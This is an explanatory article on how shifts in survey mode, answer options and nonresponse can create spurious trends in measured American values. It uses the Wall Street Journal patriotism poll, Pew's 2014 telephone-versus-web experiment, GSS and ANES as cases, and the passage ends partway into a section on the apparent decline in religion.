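# How Survey Mode, Question Wording and Panel Dropout Distort Measured Value Change

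## What a trend in survey answers is made of

Repeated surveys, in which new samples of a population answer the same questions every year or two, are the main evidence that a country's values have changed. Sociologists and journalists rely on them, and language model developers now use them to judge whose opinions a model reproduces. But survey organisations also change their methods, which can shift the results even when nobody's opinions have changed.

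Patriotism in the United States appeared to fall much more in a poll that moved from telephone to web than in one that stayed on the telephone. In 2019, 61 percent of adults told telephone interviewers for *The Wall Street Journal* that patriotism was very important to them. In March 2023, when nearly all respondents answered on the web, 38 percent said so. Gallup, which continued to interview by telephone, asks a similar question about pride in being American. Its share of "extremely proud" respondents fell from 45 to 39 percent over the same four years, as Frank Newport reported in Gallup's *Measuring Trends in Americans' Personal Values*.

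*US values in flux?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2023) reports that the public reacted to the Journal's poll mostly by lamenting a nation in decline, as in the Axios headline *Rot of nation's core values quantified by single poll* (2023). In *Why this extremely viral poll result might not be real* (2023), the pollster Patrick Ruffini wrote that he would have assumed a mistake if his own firm had produced such numbers, and he blamed the move from telephone to web. The Journal had conceded that differences of method "might account for a small portion of the reported decline". The size of that portion is hard to tell from the headline figures, so estimating it requires separating the trend into its components.

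### Values, attitudes and answers

A value is a general and fairly stable standard of what matters in life, such as loyalty to one's country. An attitude is a judgement for or against something more specific, such as a president, a tax or a law against burning the flag. A recorded answer is the option one respondent picked on one day in reply to one wording, usually from a list somebody else wrote. Researchers see only recorded answers. They infer attitudes from these answers, and they infer values either from patterns among attitudes or from blunt questions like the Journal's.

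Whether Americans appear to value having children less than they used to can depend on the survey question. The Journal's pollsters ask directly how important having children is, and the share answering "very important" fell from 59 percent in 1998 to 43 percent in 2019 and 30 percent in 2023. Gallup counts people who have children, want them or wish they had had them, and their combined share was 94 percent in 2003 and 90 percent in 2023. Both sets of figures may be accurate, because a contented parent can still hesitate to call parenthood a very important value, and many people want children but put them off.

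### Modes, samples, response rates and weights

Survey mode is how an organisation collects answers, whether face to face, by telephone, on the web or on paper. Modes can overlap. In the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long series of voter surveys, face-to-face respondents answered some sensitive questions on the interviewer's laptop without the interviewer taking part. Interview length can also differ between modes. ANES (2025) reports a median pre-election interview of about 93 minutes face to face and 63 minutes for the new web sample.

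In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who might have clicked on an advertisement or signed up to earn rewards, and a given citizen's chance of being in it is unknown. Web surveys can use either kind of sample. The Journal's 2023 respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by randomly sampling households.

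Even a good address list can lead a survey to miss some households. American surveys usually use the Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, which includes some buildings where several households share a single mail slot. *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study* (DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues, 2022) explains that the 2020 election study left out such buildings when they had more than four units, because nobody could reliably tell the households apart. Shared-slot addresses of all sizes make up 2.9 percent of residential addresses nationally but about 20 percent of housing units in New York City, and their tenants are more likely to be poor.

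Most people selected for a survey don't take part. The response rate, which is the share of eligible people selected who complete the survey, was 33 percent for the face-to-face sample and 36 percent for the new web sample in the 2024 election study. In a panel, the losses at each stage multiply. According to NORC (2023), 20.6 percent of sampled households had joined AmeriSpeak, 79.9 percent of those had stayed, and 25.5 percent of the panel members invited to the Journal's poll completed it, for a cumulative response rate of 4.3 percent. A low rate is only a warning, because the bias depends on how much the people who answer differ from those who don't.

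Analysts usually correct for uneven response rates by weighting. If people without a college degree make up 60 percent of adults but 45 percent of respondents, the analyst counts each of them about 1.33 times (60/45). NORC weighted the Journal's poll to census figures on age, gender, race and ethnicity, education and region. Weighting works to the extent that respondents in each group resemble the non-respondents in the same group. Weighting by education cannot correct the results if graduates who answer surveys are more civic-minded than graduates who don't.

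Weighting also reduces precision. A simple random sample of 1,019 people, the size of the Journal's poll, has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. NORC reported a margin of 4.1 points after accounting for the weights and the sample design, which is roughly the margin for a simple random sample of 570 people.

### Three long-running programmes

Much of what researchers know about American opinion comes from three programmes, and all three have moved at least partly to the web.

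NORC has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. It covers subjects from religion to gun control and normally keeps its wording and sampling fixed so that years can be compared. There were early exceptions. From 1972 to 1974 interviewers filled quotas within city blocks, according to the GSS's *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*, and until 2006 the survey left out people who could not be interviewed in English. NORC notes that the vast majority of interviews up to 2018 were face to face, with the telephone as a fallback. Because of the pandemic, NORC changed its method for the 2021 survey, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021, and sent letters asking people to fill in a web questionnaire (NORC, *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook*). In 2022 and 2024 it combined face-to-face, web and telephone interviews.

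ANES has surveyed voters around presidential elections since 1948, and every study through 2016 included face-to-face interviews. ANES added web interviews in 2012, according to the *ANES Time Series* page of Dominic Ricottone's wiki, and in 2016 it again ran face-to-face and web samples in parallel. In 2020 DeBell and colleagues had to abandon face-to-face interviewing, and 7,782 of the 8,280 pre-election interviews took place on the web.

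ANES's *2024 Time Series Study* resumed face-to-face interviews but did not return to the old design. Of its 5,521 pre-election interviews, 4,234 were on the web, 966 face to face, 245 on paper and 76 by telephone. After the election, ANES re-interviewed 925 members of its in-person sample, but only 354 of them face to face; the rest answered by video or telephone. So even a comparison of the same people a few weeks apart can mix survey modes.

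Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling and research organisation, used to conduct its surveys mainly by dialling random telephone numbers. In 2014 it set up its American Trends Panel to supplement those surveys (Pew Research Center, 2015) and recruited the first members from a telephone survey of 10,013 adults. Internet users, then 89 percent of adults, answered online, and everyone else answered by other means. The panel gradually replaced telephone surveys as calling became harder and more expensive (Pew Research Center, 2019).

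| Programme | Years | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| GSS | 1972–2018 | Face to face |
| GSS | 2021 | Web, some telephone |
| GSS | 2022, 2024 | Face to face, web and telephone |
| ANES | 1948–2008 | Mainly face to face |
| ANES | 2012, 2016 | Parallel face-to-face and web samples |
| ANES | 2020 | Web, with a few video and telephone interviews |
| ANES | 2024 | Mostly web, plus a face-to-face sample |
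| Pew | Before 2014 | Telephone |
| Pew | 2014 onwards | Online panel, gradually replacing the telephone |

### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose a survey records the share of people who call patriotism very important. That share can miss the truth in two systematic ways. Selection error is the gap between the people who took part, after weighting, and the whole population. Measurement error is the gap between what those people recorded and what they actually think. Leaving aside the luck of the draw, the recorded share is the true share plus the two errors, and subtracting one year from another gives an identity:

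**observed change = real change + change in selection error + change in measurement error**

In this invented example, interviewers conduct the first survey and respondents fill in the second on the web. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | Year 1, interviewer | Year 2, web | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| Selection error | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| Measurement error | +6 | +1 | −5 |
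| Recorded share | 62 | 52 | −10 |

Newspapers would report a ten-point fall when the true fall was two points. Both surveys contain errors, but the trend is distorted because those errors differ. If the organisation had sent interviewers in both years and made the same errors each time, it would have recorded 62 and then 60. Both levels would be ten points too high, but the trend would be right. This is the reason to keep an imperfect method unchanged. NORC's *What's New in 2022* acknowledges that face-to-face interviewing had its own effects on answers to the GSS, but those effects were consistent from year to year because the mode stayed the same.

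That argument depends on a constant method producing constant error, which is only roughly true. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) notes that response rates have been falling around the world. An organisation can therefore use the same method for decades and end up reaching a different part of the public.

A larger sample reduces random error but does not remove the eight spurious points from the measured ten-point fall. With 1,000 simple random respondents in each year, the 95 percent confidence interval around that fall runs from about 5.7 to 14.3 points. With 100,000 in each year, it runs from 9.6 to 10.4. Neither interval contains the true figure of 2. With only 200 respondents a year, the interval does contain it, but only because it is so wide, running from about 0.3 to 19.7. Weighting can reduce selection error. If the only selection problem were that interviewers reached too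 many old people, weighting both surveys by age might remove the three points due to selection. The analyst would then report a fall of seven points, five of them still due to measurement.

The figure in the row for the true share can't be checked for a value such as patriotism, because there is no official record of it as there is of votes. Ruffini thinks people are probably more honest on the web, while NORC declines to call either mode correct. To measure a trend, researchers can take either mode as the standard and ask how answers in that mode would have moved. The choice often doesn't matter, but it does when the gap between the modes is changing. Suppose 60 percent of people would have given a particular answer face to face and 55 percent on the web in the first year, and 56 and 53 percent in the second. A survey that switched from interviewers to the web between those years would record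 a fall of seven points, of which four are real by the face-to-face standard and two by the web standard.

### When the method changes in the year of a real event

The identity has one known quantity, the observed change, and three unknown ones. If answers jump when the method changes in a quiet year, an analyst can usually suspect the method. The pandemic removed this clue because it gave Americans plausible reasons to think differently about government, religion and their neighbours, and also forced the GSS to stop interviewing mainly face to face. Every GSS up to 2018 was both mainly face to face and pre-pandemic, while the 2021 survey was neither, so a mode effect and a real shift fit the series equally well. In 2021 NORC also changed question wording, the handling of "don't know" answers and how it chose a respondent within each household. NORC's *What's New in 2024* asks people who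 publish GSS results from 2021, 2022 and 2024 to warn readers that changes may reflect real opinion, the new methods or both.

More years of data may not show whether values changed or the survey method changed the answers. If the answers stay at their new level under the new method, the cause could be a lasting change in values or a lasting effect of answering online. A return to the old level would suggest that the pandemic had shifted opinion temporarily, but only if the method had stayed the same, and the GSS changed its method again in 2022.

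A shift in survey answers can be so large that a change in method is the likelier explanation. In the Journal's series, the share calling community involvement very important rose from 47 percent in 1998 to 62 percent in 2019, then dropped to 27 percent in 2023. Ruffini allowed that lockdowns might have kept people from volunteering, but found a 35-point fall in four years implausible. That seems right, but size is not much help in judging a five-point shift, which could easily be real.

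A second survey that kept its method is more informative. The Journal's and Gallup's telephone polls had given similar figures on the importance of religion for two decades. Respectively, 62 and 61 percent answered "very important" in 1998, and 48 and 49 percent did in 2019. The Journal then switched to the web and its figure fell nine points, while Gallup kept to the telephone and its figure fell four. If the two would otherwise have kept moving together, the change of method accounts for about five points. That estimate is uncertain, because it combines four percentages and so has a margin of error of at least six points when each poll has about a thousand respondents. The same subtraction for patriotism gives 17 points, too large a difference to be due to chance, but the two organisations ask about patriotism with different questions and scales. Newport concluded that the effect of the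 mode was unknown, but suspected that the steadier Gallup series was closer to the truth.

NORC has since built a mode comparison into the GSS. In 2022 and 2024, it randomly assigned households to be offered either the web questionnaire or a face-to-face interview first, so both groups had lived through the same pandemic when they answered.

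## How an interviewer or a screen changes the answer

When a poll moves from the telephone to the web, some respondents tick an answer they would not have given aloud. This is the measurement effect, and it would occur even if the same people took part both times. Survey researchers look for its causes in the four steps of answering a question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and reporting it. An interviewer can help or hinder the respondent at every step.

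### From the question to the recorded answer

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* describes a 2014 experiment in which telephone and web respondents answered a long question on race and ethnicity almost identically, although long questions ought to cause more trouble by telephone. Telephone respondents have to remember a question and all its options, though they can ask the interviewer to repeat it. Web respondents can reread it, but nobody notices if they misunderstand.

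Some misunderstandings probably have little to do with survey mode. Brenner (2018), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, argues that many people treat a question about how often they go to services as a question about whether they are churchgoers. A woman who considers herself a loyal member of her congregation may answer "every week" in good faith, whether to an interviewer or on a screen, even if she missed half the services.

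Telephone respondents may hurry their answers, because recall takes time and silence on the telephone is awkward. When Pew Research Center asked how often people had seen a doctor in the past year, the answers were nearly the same by telephone and on the web, but 15 percent of telephone respondents said they had gone by a general impression, against 7 percent of web respondents. They may have been hurrying, or they may have picked that explanation because it was the last of four that the interviewer read out. On two factual knowledge questions, web respondents took seven or eight seconds longer than telephone respondents, long enough to start looking something up. If many had cheated, one would expect them to have done better on both questions, but they did not.

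Many people have no settled opinion, so they form one on the spot, and the order of the options can affect their answer. Listeners tend to favour the last option because it is the easiest to remember (a recency effect), while readers tend to favour the first (a primacy effect). Suppose 45 percent of people firmly prefer option A, 45 percent firmly prefer option B, and the other 10 percent take whichever comes easiest. If A always comes first, it gets 45 percent by telephone and 55 percent on the web. Pollsters can cancel out the order effect by reversing the list for a random half of respondents.

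People also save effort by giving answers that take less thought than the question needs, such as choosing "agree" all the way down a list. Survey researchers call this "satisficing". Endres, Hillygus and colleagues, in *A Randomized Experiment Evaluating Survey Mode Effects for Video Interviewing*, compared the same 157 people with and without an interviewer. The participants, all local research volunteers, filled in a web questionnaire and then visited an office, where an interviewer asked them many of the same questions, either in person or by video. They listed an average of 2.5 important problems facing the country on the web, compared with 2.8 by video and 2.9 in person. On the web, 31 percent failed to give a substantive answer to at least one of 44 questions, against 17 percent in the interviews, and 23 percent gave identical answers throughout at least one set of questions where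 that made little sense, against 15 percent in the interviews.

Selection cannot explain those gaps, since the same people answered in both modes. Practice might explain some of them, because everyone did the web questionnaire first and half returned for the interview within about a day. Practice seems to explain the longer list of national problems better than it explains the drop in identical answers.

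An interviewer can also record "I don't know" when a respondent volunteers it, without having offered it as an option. A web designer must either show a "don't know" button, which attracts people who would otherwise have picked a side, or omit it, which pushes undecided people to pick a side or skip the question. In Pew Research Center's experiment, the web page offered "Never heard of/Not sure" for ratings of politicians, while interviewers accepted such answers only if respondents volunteered them. On the web, 40 percent did not rate Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, compared with 31 percent by telephone. The button made no difference for Hillary Clinton or George W. Bush, whom nearly everyone could rate. Pew has found that web surveys without such a button usually produce less item nonresponse than telephone surveys.

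In the last step of answering, respondents decide whether to disclose the judgement they have formed. Social desirability bias affects this decision, and so does politeness, since some people soften an opinion to keep a conversation pleasant. On questions about immigrants, Endres and colleagues found that 36 percent of participants gave more favourable answers to the interviewer than they had on the web, while 15 percent gave less favourable ones. For income, 28 percent reported a higher figure to the interviewer and 13 percent a lower one. The average shifts in attitude were small, though. Interviews lowered the racial resentment score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

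### Pew's 2014 experiment

Pew's experiment is much larger and closer to ordinary polling. In July and August 2014, Pew Research Center took the members of its American Trends Panel who normally answered online and randomly assigned half of them to a telephone interview. It completed 1,494 interviews by telephone and 1,509 on the web, and weighted each group separately to match the American public. Both groups answered the same 60 questions, on topics from politics to health.

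The median difference between the modes was 5 percentage points, the mean was 5.5 and the largest was 18. On eight questions the difference was at least ten points. These figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because for each question Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the widest gap, whichever gave the larger difference. Chance also inflates them. Even if mode had no effect, two simple random groups of this size would differ by about 1.5 points on average on an evenly split question. Most of the differences below five points were not statistically significant.

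| Answer | Telephone (%) | Web (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62 | 44 |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43 | 29 |
| Gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination | 62 | 48 |
| Hispanic people face a lot of discrimination | 54 | 42 |
| Black people face a lot of discrimination | 54 | 44 |
| Talks to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58 | 47 |
| Lacked money for food at some point in the past year | 20 | 28 |
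| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19 | 27 |
| Volunteered in the past year | 61 | 58 |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50 | 51 |

In Pew's telephone polls from 2009 to 2014, just under two-thirds of respondents said gay and lesbian people faced a lot of discrimination. In the experiment, 48 percent of web respondents said so. Without the telephone half of the experiment for comparison, the web figure would have falsely suggested a sudden fall.

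Social desirability is consistent with most of the large differences between telephone and web answers. Of the 21 questions that differed by at least seven points, 16 were about politicians, personal troubles and satisfactions, discrimination, neighbours or churchgoing, and the telephone answers to all 16 were more polite or flattering. Social desirability is much less useful for predicting which questions will differ. The share of people who called themselves very satisfied with their family life was 18 points higher when they spoke to an interviewer, but the share who said they were happy did not change. Answers about chatting with neighbours differed clearly, while those about volunteering did not, even though volunteering is at least as creditable. Trust in other people, the importance of religion and perceived discrimination against women showed no significant difference. Pollsters therefore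 have to test a particular question to know whether it is safe to move to the web.

For politicians, the extra hostility on the web came mainly from the other party's supporters. Among Republicans and people leaning Republican, 36 percent told an interviewer that they had a very unfavourable view of Clinton, and 53 percent said so on the web. Democrats' unfavourable ratings of her did not change with the mode. Among Democrats, 44 percent rated Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, very unfavourably by telephone, and 63 percent did so on the web. Favourable ratings differed less between modes, with Clinton's at 57 percent by telephone and 53 percent on the web. Measuring partisan hostility with ANES's ratings of the parties raises the same problem.

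Survey mode can shift answers in opposite directions in different groups. Half of white respondents told a telephone interviewer that black people face a lot of discrimination, but only 37 percent said so on the web. Among black respondents, the figure was 71 percent by telephone and 86 percent on the web. The overall difference of ten points combines a 13-point drop among white respondents with a 15-point rise among black respondents. Even if nobody had changed their mind, a pollster who switched from telephone to web would find that the gap between black and white Americans had grown from 21 points to 49.

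Pew suggests that black respondents toned down their answers to stay on good terms with the interviewer. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning Hispanic respondents should have played down discrimination against Hispanic people. Instead, 61 percent reported a lot of it by telephone, compared with 41 percent on the web. The samples are also small. Judging by the shares Pew gives, roughly 135 black panel members took part by telephone and 90 on the web, so the 15-point difference has a margin of error of at least ten points.

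Survey mode also affected groups unevenly on a question about money. By telephone, 23 percent of non-white respondents and 21 percent of white respondents said that cost had kept them from seeing a doctor in the past year. On the web, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. Someone with only the telephone results would conclude that the two groups had similar access to a doctor.

### What random assignment can and cannot rule out

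Pew assigned people to a mode at random, so the two groups were alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody measured. Any difference in their answers therefore comes from the mode or from chance, provided that the same kinds of people completed the survey in each group. If people had chosen their own mode, those who chose the web might have been younger or less sociable, and that could have caused the difference in answers.

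That condition held only roughly. Completion rates were almost equal, at 64 percent on the web and 63 percent by telephone, but the mix of respondents differed. Among panel members who had answered all three previous surveys, 97 percent completed the web version and 83 percent the telephone version. Among those who had missed at least one, 32 percent completed the web version and 44 percent the telephone version. Black panel members were also more likely to complete the survey by telephone (56 percent) than on the web (42 percent), which is another reason to be cautious about the exact size of their 15-point difference.

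Pew Research Center repeated several of its analyses with controls for past participation and found very similar results except on internet use. In the web group, 36 percent said they used the internet constantly, compared with 28 percent in the telephone group, a gap of eight points. But the web group also contained more people who had described themselves as heavy social media users months earlier. When Pew compared heavy and lighter users separately, the gap was five points for both. So about five of the eight points look like a measurement effect and three like a selection effect.

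Most participants had completed at least one web survey after the telephone survey through which Pew Research Center recruited them. Pew notes that such experienced respondents may be less affected by survey mode than members of the public answering for the first time. They know what an interview is like and are probably less inclined to rush or to choose the last option they hear. The questions had already worked well in telephone surveys, so the experiment included few of the cumbersome ones that cause trouble in one mode or the other. The participants' experience and the choice of questions may both have made the measured effects smaller than they would be in a fresh sample. The experiment also excluded people without internet access, who might find a web survey even harder.

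### Grids and unread answers on the General Social Survey

Moving a questionnaire to the web removes the interviewer and also requires design choices. For decades, the forms GSS interviewers used included some answers that they did not read aloud. If they asked whether most people can be trusted and the respondent said "it depends", they recorded that. NORC calls these volunteered responses, and on the web it had to either display them as options or drop them.

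*The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, a NORC methodological report by Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024), reports an experiment on 19 questions in which a random half of the GSS's web respondents saw the extra answer. The GSS had 3,561 web respondents in 2021 and 1,636 in 2022, though not all of them received every question.

Displaying the extra answer had large effects. In 2022, web respondents were asked whether it is a good idea for older people to live with their grown children. When the only choices were yes and no, 67 percent said yes. When "it depends" was also on the screen, 64 percent chose it and 26 percent said yes. The next table gives results for two other questions. The web columns combine 2021 and 2022, and the last row for each question leaves out everyone who did not take a side.

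| | Interviewer, 2018 | Interviewer, 2022 | Web, extra answer hidden | Web, extra answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal (%) | 59 | 68 | 75 | 62 |
| No opinion (%) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Legal, among those taking a side (%) | 63 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| Most people can be trusted (%) | 34 | 26 | 35 | 18 |
| It depends (%) | 5 | 9 | 0 | 38 |
| Can be trusted, among those taking a side (%) | 36 | 29 | 35 | 28 |

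The two web versions of the survey differed only in an extra option on the screen. Compared with the 2018 interviews, support for legal marijuana rose by 16 points in one version and by three in the other. Trust in other people held steady or halved, depending on the version.

Leaving out people without an opinion makes the two web versions agree on marijuana, with 75 percent in favour in both, which suggests that the undecided would have split much like everyone else. The same adjustment doesn't work for trust, where the versions still differ by seven points, and it fails badly on whether courts are too harsh with criminals. In 2022, 28 percent of those who took a side said "too harshly" when "about right" was hidden, but only 16 percent did when it was visible, so the middle answer had evidently drawn more heavily from people who would otherwise have said "too harshly". Sparkman and colleagues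 advise extreme caution in combining the two versions.

The pattern by education suggests that avoiding thought is only part of why people choose the extra answers. On trust, people with graduate degrees had 3.7 times the odds of choosing "it depends" compared with people who had not finished high school, which looks more like a considered view that the question is too crude. When the question was whether men are better suited emotionally to politics than women, and the extra answer was "don't know", graduates had lower odds of choosing it and men had 2.3 times the odds of women. Some of those men may have been hiding an opinion they expected others to dislike, even with no interviewer present.

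Grids had far less effect on answers. A grid puts several questions on one screen with shared answer columns, which saves time but makes it easy to tick straight down a column. Sparkman and colleagues compared separate screens with small grids, using seven questions on when abortion should be legal and four on whether a person has a right to end their own life. A programming error spoiled the 2021 suicide questions, leaving 18 comparisons. Two showed significant differences at the 5 percent level, where about one would be expected by chance, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

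One of those two was odd. In 2021, 60 percent of the grid group and 55 percent of the other group said abortion should be legal for any reason, but that question appeared alone on its screen in both versions, so any effect would have had to come from the grids before it. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the two versions as equivalent, as the report recommends. However, these grids had at most four rows and offered only yes or no, and longer ones may distort answers more. In the experiment by Endres and colleagues, the web questionnaire laid out only one set of questions as a grid, on American identity. In that grid, 18.5 percent of participants gave the same answer to every question, compared with 12.1 percent when an interviewer asked the questions one at a time.

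### Checking answers against records

These experiments can't show which mode is nearer the truth, because they compare answers only with other answers. For some behaviour, though, researchers can check answers against records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a live telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire, and checked their answers against the university's files. Graduates who had failed a course were more likely to deny it to the interviewer than on the web. Because the study combined random assignment with records, it is strong evidence that people report this kind of failure more accurately on the web than to an interviewer.

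Churchgoing is harder to verify. Researchers can count heads at services or, without mentioning church, ask people how they spent their time. In a time-diary survey, respondents describe what they did on a particular day, so those who stayed home on Sunday do not have to admit that they missed church. Lohr (2025), in *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, recommends this method to reduce social desirability bias and traces the idea to Presser and Stinson (1998), in *Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance*.

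Catholics' answers about Mass attendance in self-administered surveys come close to the results of headcounts and time diaries. In 2005, about a third of American Catholics told telephone interviewers that they went to Mass every week, according to the Catholic research blog Nineteen Sixty-four (2013). The figure was 23 percent in a self-administered survey and in the mid-twenties in headcounts and time diaries. The Public Religion Research Institute's *I Know What You Did Last Sunday* also found more reported churchgoing by telephone than online. The gap varied by denomination. Christianity Today reported weekly attendance of 54 percent by telephone and 40 percent online among black Protestants, but 65 and 60 percent among white evangelicals.

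PRRI's two modes used separate samples, however, so its gaps may include selection effects. Pew Research Center (2021) likewise found far less churchgoing in self-administered surveys than in random telephone polls. In Pew's randomised experiment, nearly the same share reported attending at least weekly by telephone (32 percent) and on the web (31 percent), but more web respondents (43 percent) than telephone respondents (36 percent) said they seldom or never went. Some of the larger gaps in the other comparisons probably come from who took part, although Pew's panel members, who were used to surveys, may also have been less sensitive to the interviewer.

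Location records suggest that both modes can be badly wrong. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used data from about 2.1 million smartphones to see who visited a place of worship on its main day of services between April 2019 and February 2020. Only 5 percent did so in at least 36 of 47 weeks, whereas about 22 percent of Americans say in surveys that they attend weekly. Some worshippers leave their phones at home or meet in rented halls, which would make 5 percent too low, but 87 percent of the people Pope surveyed said they always or almost always took their phones to services. Counting visits on any day of the week, including those for choir concerts and preschools, raised the figure only to 9 percent.

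A one-point difference between telephone and web is small compared with a gap of that size. Brenner's explanation, that respondents are describing their identity, would explain why the error persists on the web, where there is no interviewer. Pope's data also contain a discrepancy in the opposite direction. In surveys, 46 percent of Americans say they attend church at least once a year, but 73 percent of the phones were recorded there at least once. Surveys usually tell people to leave out weddings and funerals, so this need not mean that anyone is hiding a visit.

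Voting has better records, because American states keep lists of who voted. *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (Enamorado and Imai, 2020) used name, address and age to match the 2016 ANES respondents to a national voter file of more than 180 million people. In the survey, 76 percent said they had voted, but actual turnout was about 59 percent. Among respondents listed in the file as registered nonvoters, 31 percent said they had voted.

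In ANES's parallel samples that year, web respondents overstated their turnout about as much as face-to-face respondents did. Reported turnout was 78 percent face to face and 75 percent on the web, while turnout checked against the voter file was 63 and 59 percent. The exaggeration was therefore about 15 points with an interviewer and 17 points without one, a difference well within sampling error. Without the voter file, an analyst might have attributed the three-point gap in reported turnout to greater honesty on the web, when slightly fewer web respondents had voted.

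Record checks have their own errors. Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2016), in *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, question whether the "validated" figures are more accurate, since a failed match can make a real voter look like someone who falsely claimed to have voted. Enamorado and Imai answer that voter files also contain people who have died or moved, so a match rate below the official registration rate does not prove that matching failed. Failed matches are also unlikely to explain their 31 percent figure, because it concerns people they did find in the file. Overclaiming also occurs outside academic surveys. Democracy Fund (2025) notes that the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey overstates turnout by at least a few points, even though its official estimates count everyone who gave no answer as a non-voter.

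### Attitudes, which have no record

Endres and colleagues acknowledge that, without records of attitudes to check answers against, they had to assume the less socially approved answer was more accurate. That assumption comes from studies of facts, such as failed courses, and may not hold for opinions.

The best evidence in Pew's experiment that embarrassment affects answers is that the gap between phone and web was largest among the people most likely to have a hardship to report. Among respondents who had not seen a doctor in the past year, 23 percent told an interviewer that cost had kept them from going when they needed to, compared with 46 percent on the web. There was no such difference among those who had seen a doctor. The question about lacking money for food showed a similar pattern, with a difference of 12 points among people on low incomes and eight points overall. Embarrassment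 in front of an interviewer would explain these results. It is harder to see why answering on the web would lead people to report cost problems they didn't have, and only if they hadn't seen a doctor.

People may answer web surveys carelessly because no interviewer is listening, and the skipped questions and identical answers in the lab experiment support this criticism. But carelessness does not explain the largest differences between web and telephone surveys. Careless clicking should scatter answers across all the options in every group, yet Republicans were much harsher about Clinton on the web, while Democrats' unfavourable ratings of her were unchanged.

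A more serious possibility is that people exaggerate online. A Republican alone at a screen may click "very unfavourable" out of partisan loyalty but express a milder view to anyone who asks in person. The interviewer may then have drawn out a more considered opinion or suppressed the real one, and Pew's data fit both explanations. Which answer is more useful depends on what one wants to predict. People vote in private, which favours the web answer for predicting elections, but the telephone answer may better predict how they would treat a neighbour from the other party.

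## Who answers when the method changes

A new survey method also changes who takes part. Some people who would talk to an interviewer at the door may ignore a letter inviting them to a web survey, and others may answer online but never open the door to a stranger. If these groups hold different views, the results will shift even if every respondent would give the same answers in both modes. This selection effect comes mostly from nonresponse.

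### The arithmetic of nonresponse

For a share or an average, the bias that nonresponse causes is:

**nonresponse bias = share of people who did not respond × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)**

Suppose 80 percent of the people selected don't respond, and 40 percent of respondents pray daily, compared with 50 percent of nonrespondents. The survey's figure is 8 points too low (0.8 × 10). If respondents and nonrespondents prayed equally often, nonresponse would not bias the figure, however few people answered.

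Survey organisations know how many people did not respond, but they rarely know what those people think. Researchers have therefore studied whether the response rate alone can indicate bias, and they disagree. According to *Against All Odds*, an article on random sampling when few people respond, two older meta-analyses found that response rates were a poor guide to the size of the bias. A 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, however, found that lower response rates were associated with more bias.

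The formula implies that people who would refuse both the old and new methods can make both levels wrong but cannot create a difference between them, because they are missing from both surveys. A spurious change comes from people who would answer under one method but not the other.

### Why weighting can leave the bias in place

Weighting by education does little to correct a sample when willingness to answer depends on the opinion being measured. In the invented population below, half the adults are graduates and half are religious. Among religious people, 15 percent answer the survey, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

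| Religious (%) | Graduates | Non-graduates | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Share among respondents | 33.3 | 52.9 | 42.9 |
| After weighting by education | 33.3 | 52.9 | 43.1 |

The survey's estimate is seven points too low, and weighting corrects only 0.2 of a point. Weighting restores the right number of non-graduates, but the non-graduates who answered are less religious than those who didn't. To correct for that, the analyst would have to weight by religiosity, which no census records. Trussler's *Advanced Topics in Weighting* describes the same problem with conservatives who avoid polls, where a pollster can measure ideology in the sample but has no population total to weight it to. Statisticians call this kind of nonresponse non-ignorable.

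Elections show how large the remaining error can be, because survey estimates can be compared with the true result. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, reweighted the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. With demographic weights alone, Donald Trump had 43.2 percent of the two-party vote in the survey, compared with 50.7 percent in the election.

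Even a random sample can be skewed by who chooses to respond. The 2020 ANES drew its sample at random and had a response rate of 36.7 percent, high by current standards, yet its weighted pre-election estimate put Joe Biden 11.2 points ahead, and he won by 4.5. Morris reports that ANES staff found Trump supporters had been less likely both to start the survey and to finish it, even compared with people of the same demographic groups in the same places.

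Weighting can even make an estimate worse. In an argument Morris summarises, Peter Enns and Joey Marshall of the polling firm Verasight imagine a sample with too few less-educated people, in which the less-educated people who did answer are unusually interested in politics. Counting them more heavily gives extra influence to the people who least resemble the missing ones.

### The apparent collapse of American religion

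The GSS response rate was at least 70 percent from 1975 to 2012 and 59.5 percent in 2018. It fell to 17.4 percent in 2021, when letters and a web questionnaire replaced most interviewer visits, according to Tanenbaum, Geistwhite and Wells in *A Nonresponse Bias Analysis of the 2021 General Social Survey*.

Religion appeared to decline sharply at the same time. The share of adults who said they prayed daily fell from 56 percent in 2018 to 44 percent in 2021 (Nineteen Sixty-four, 2021), and the share with no religion rose from 23 to 29 percent. Michael Hout, a sociologist at New York University, told Religion News Service that measures of strong personal faith "fell off a cliff". Those measures had previously held steady or slipped only slightly, even though church attendance had been falling for decades.

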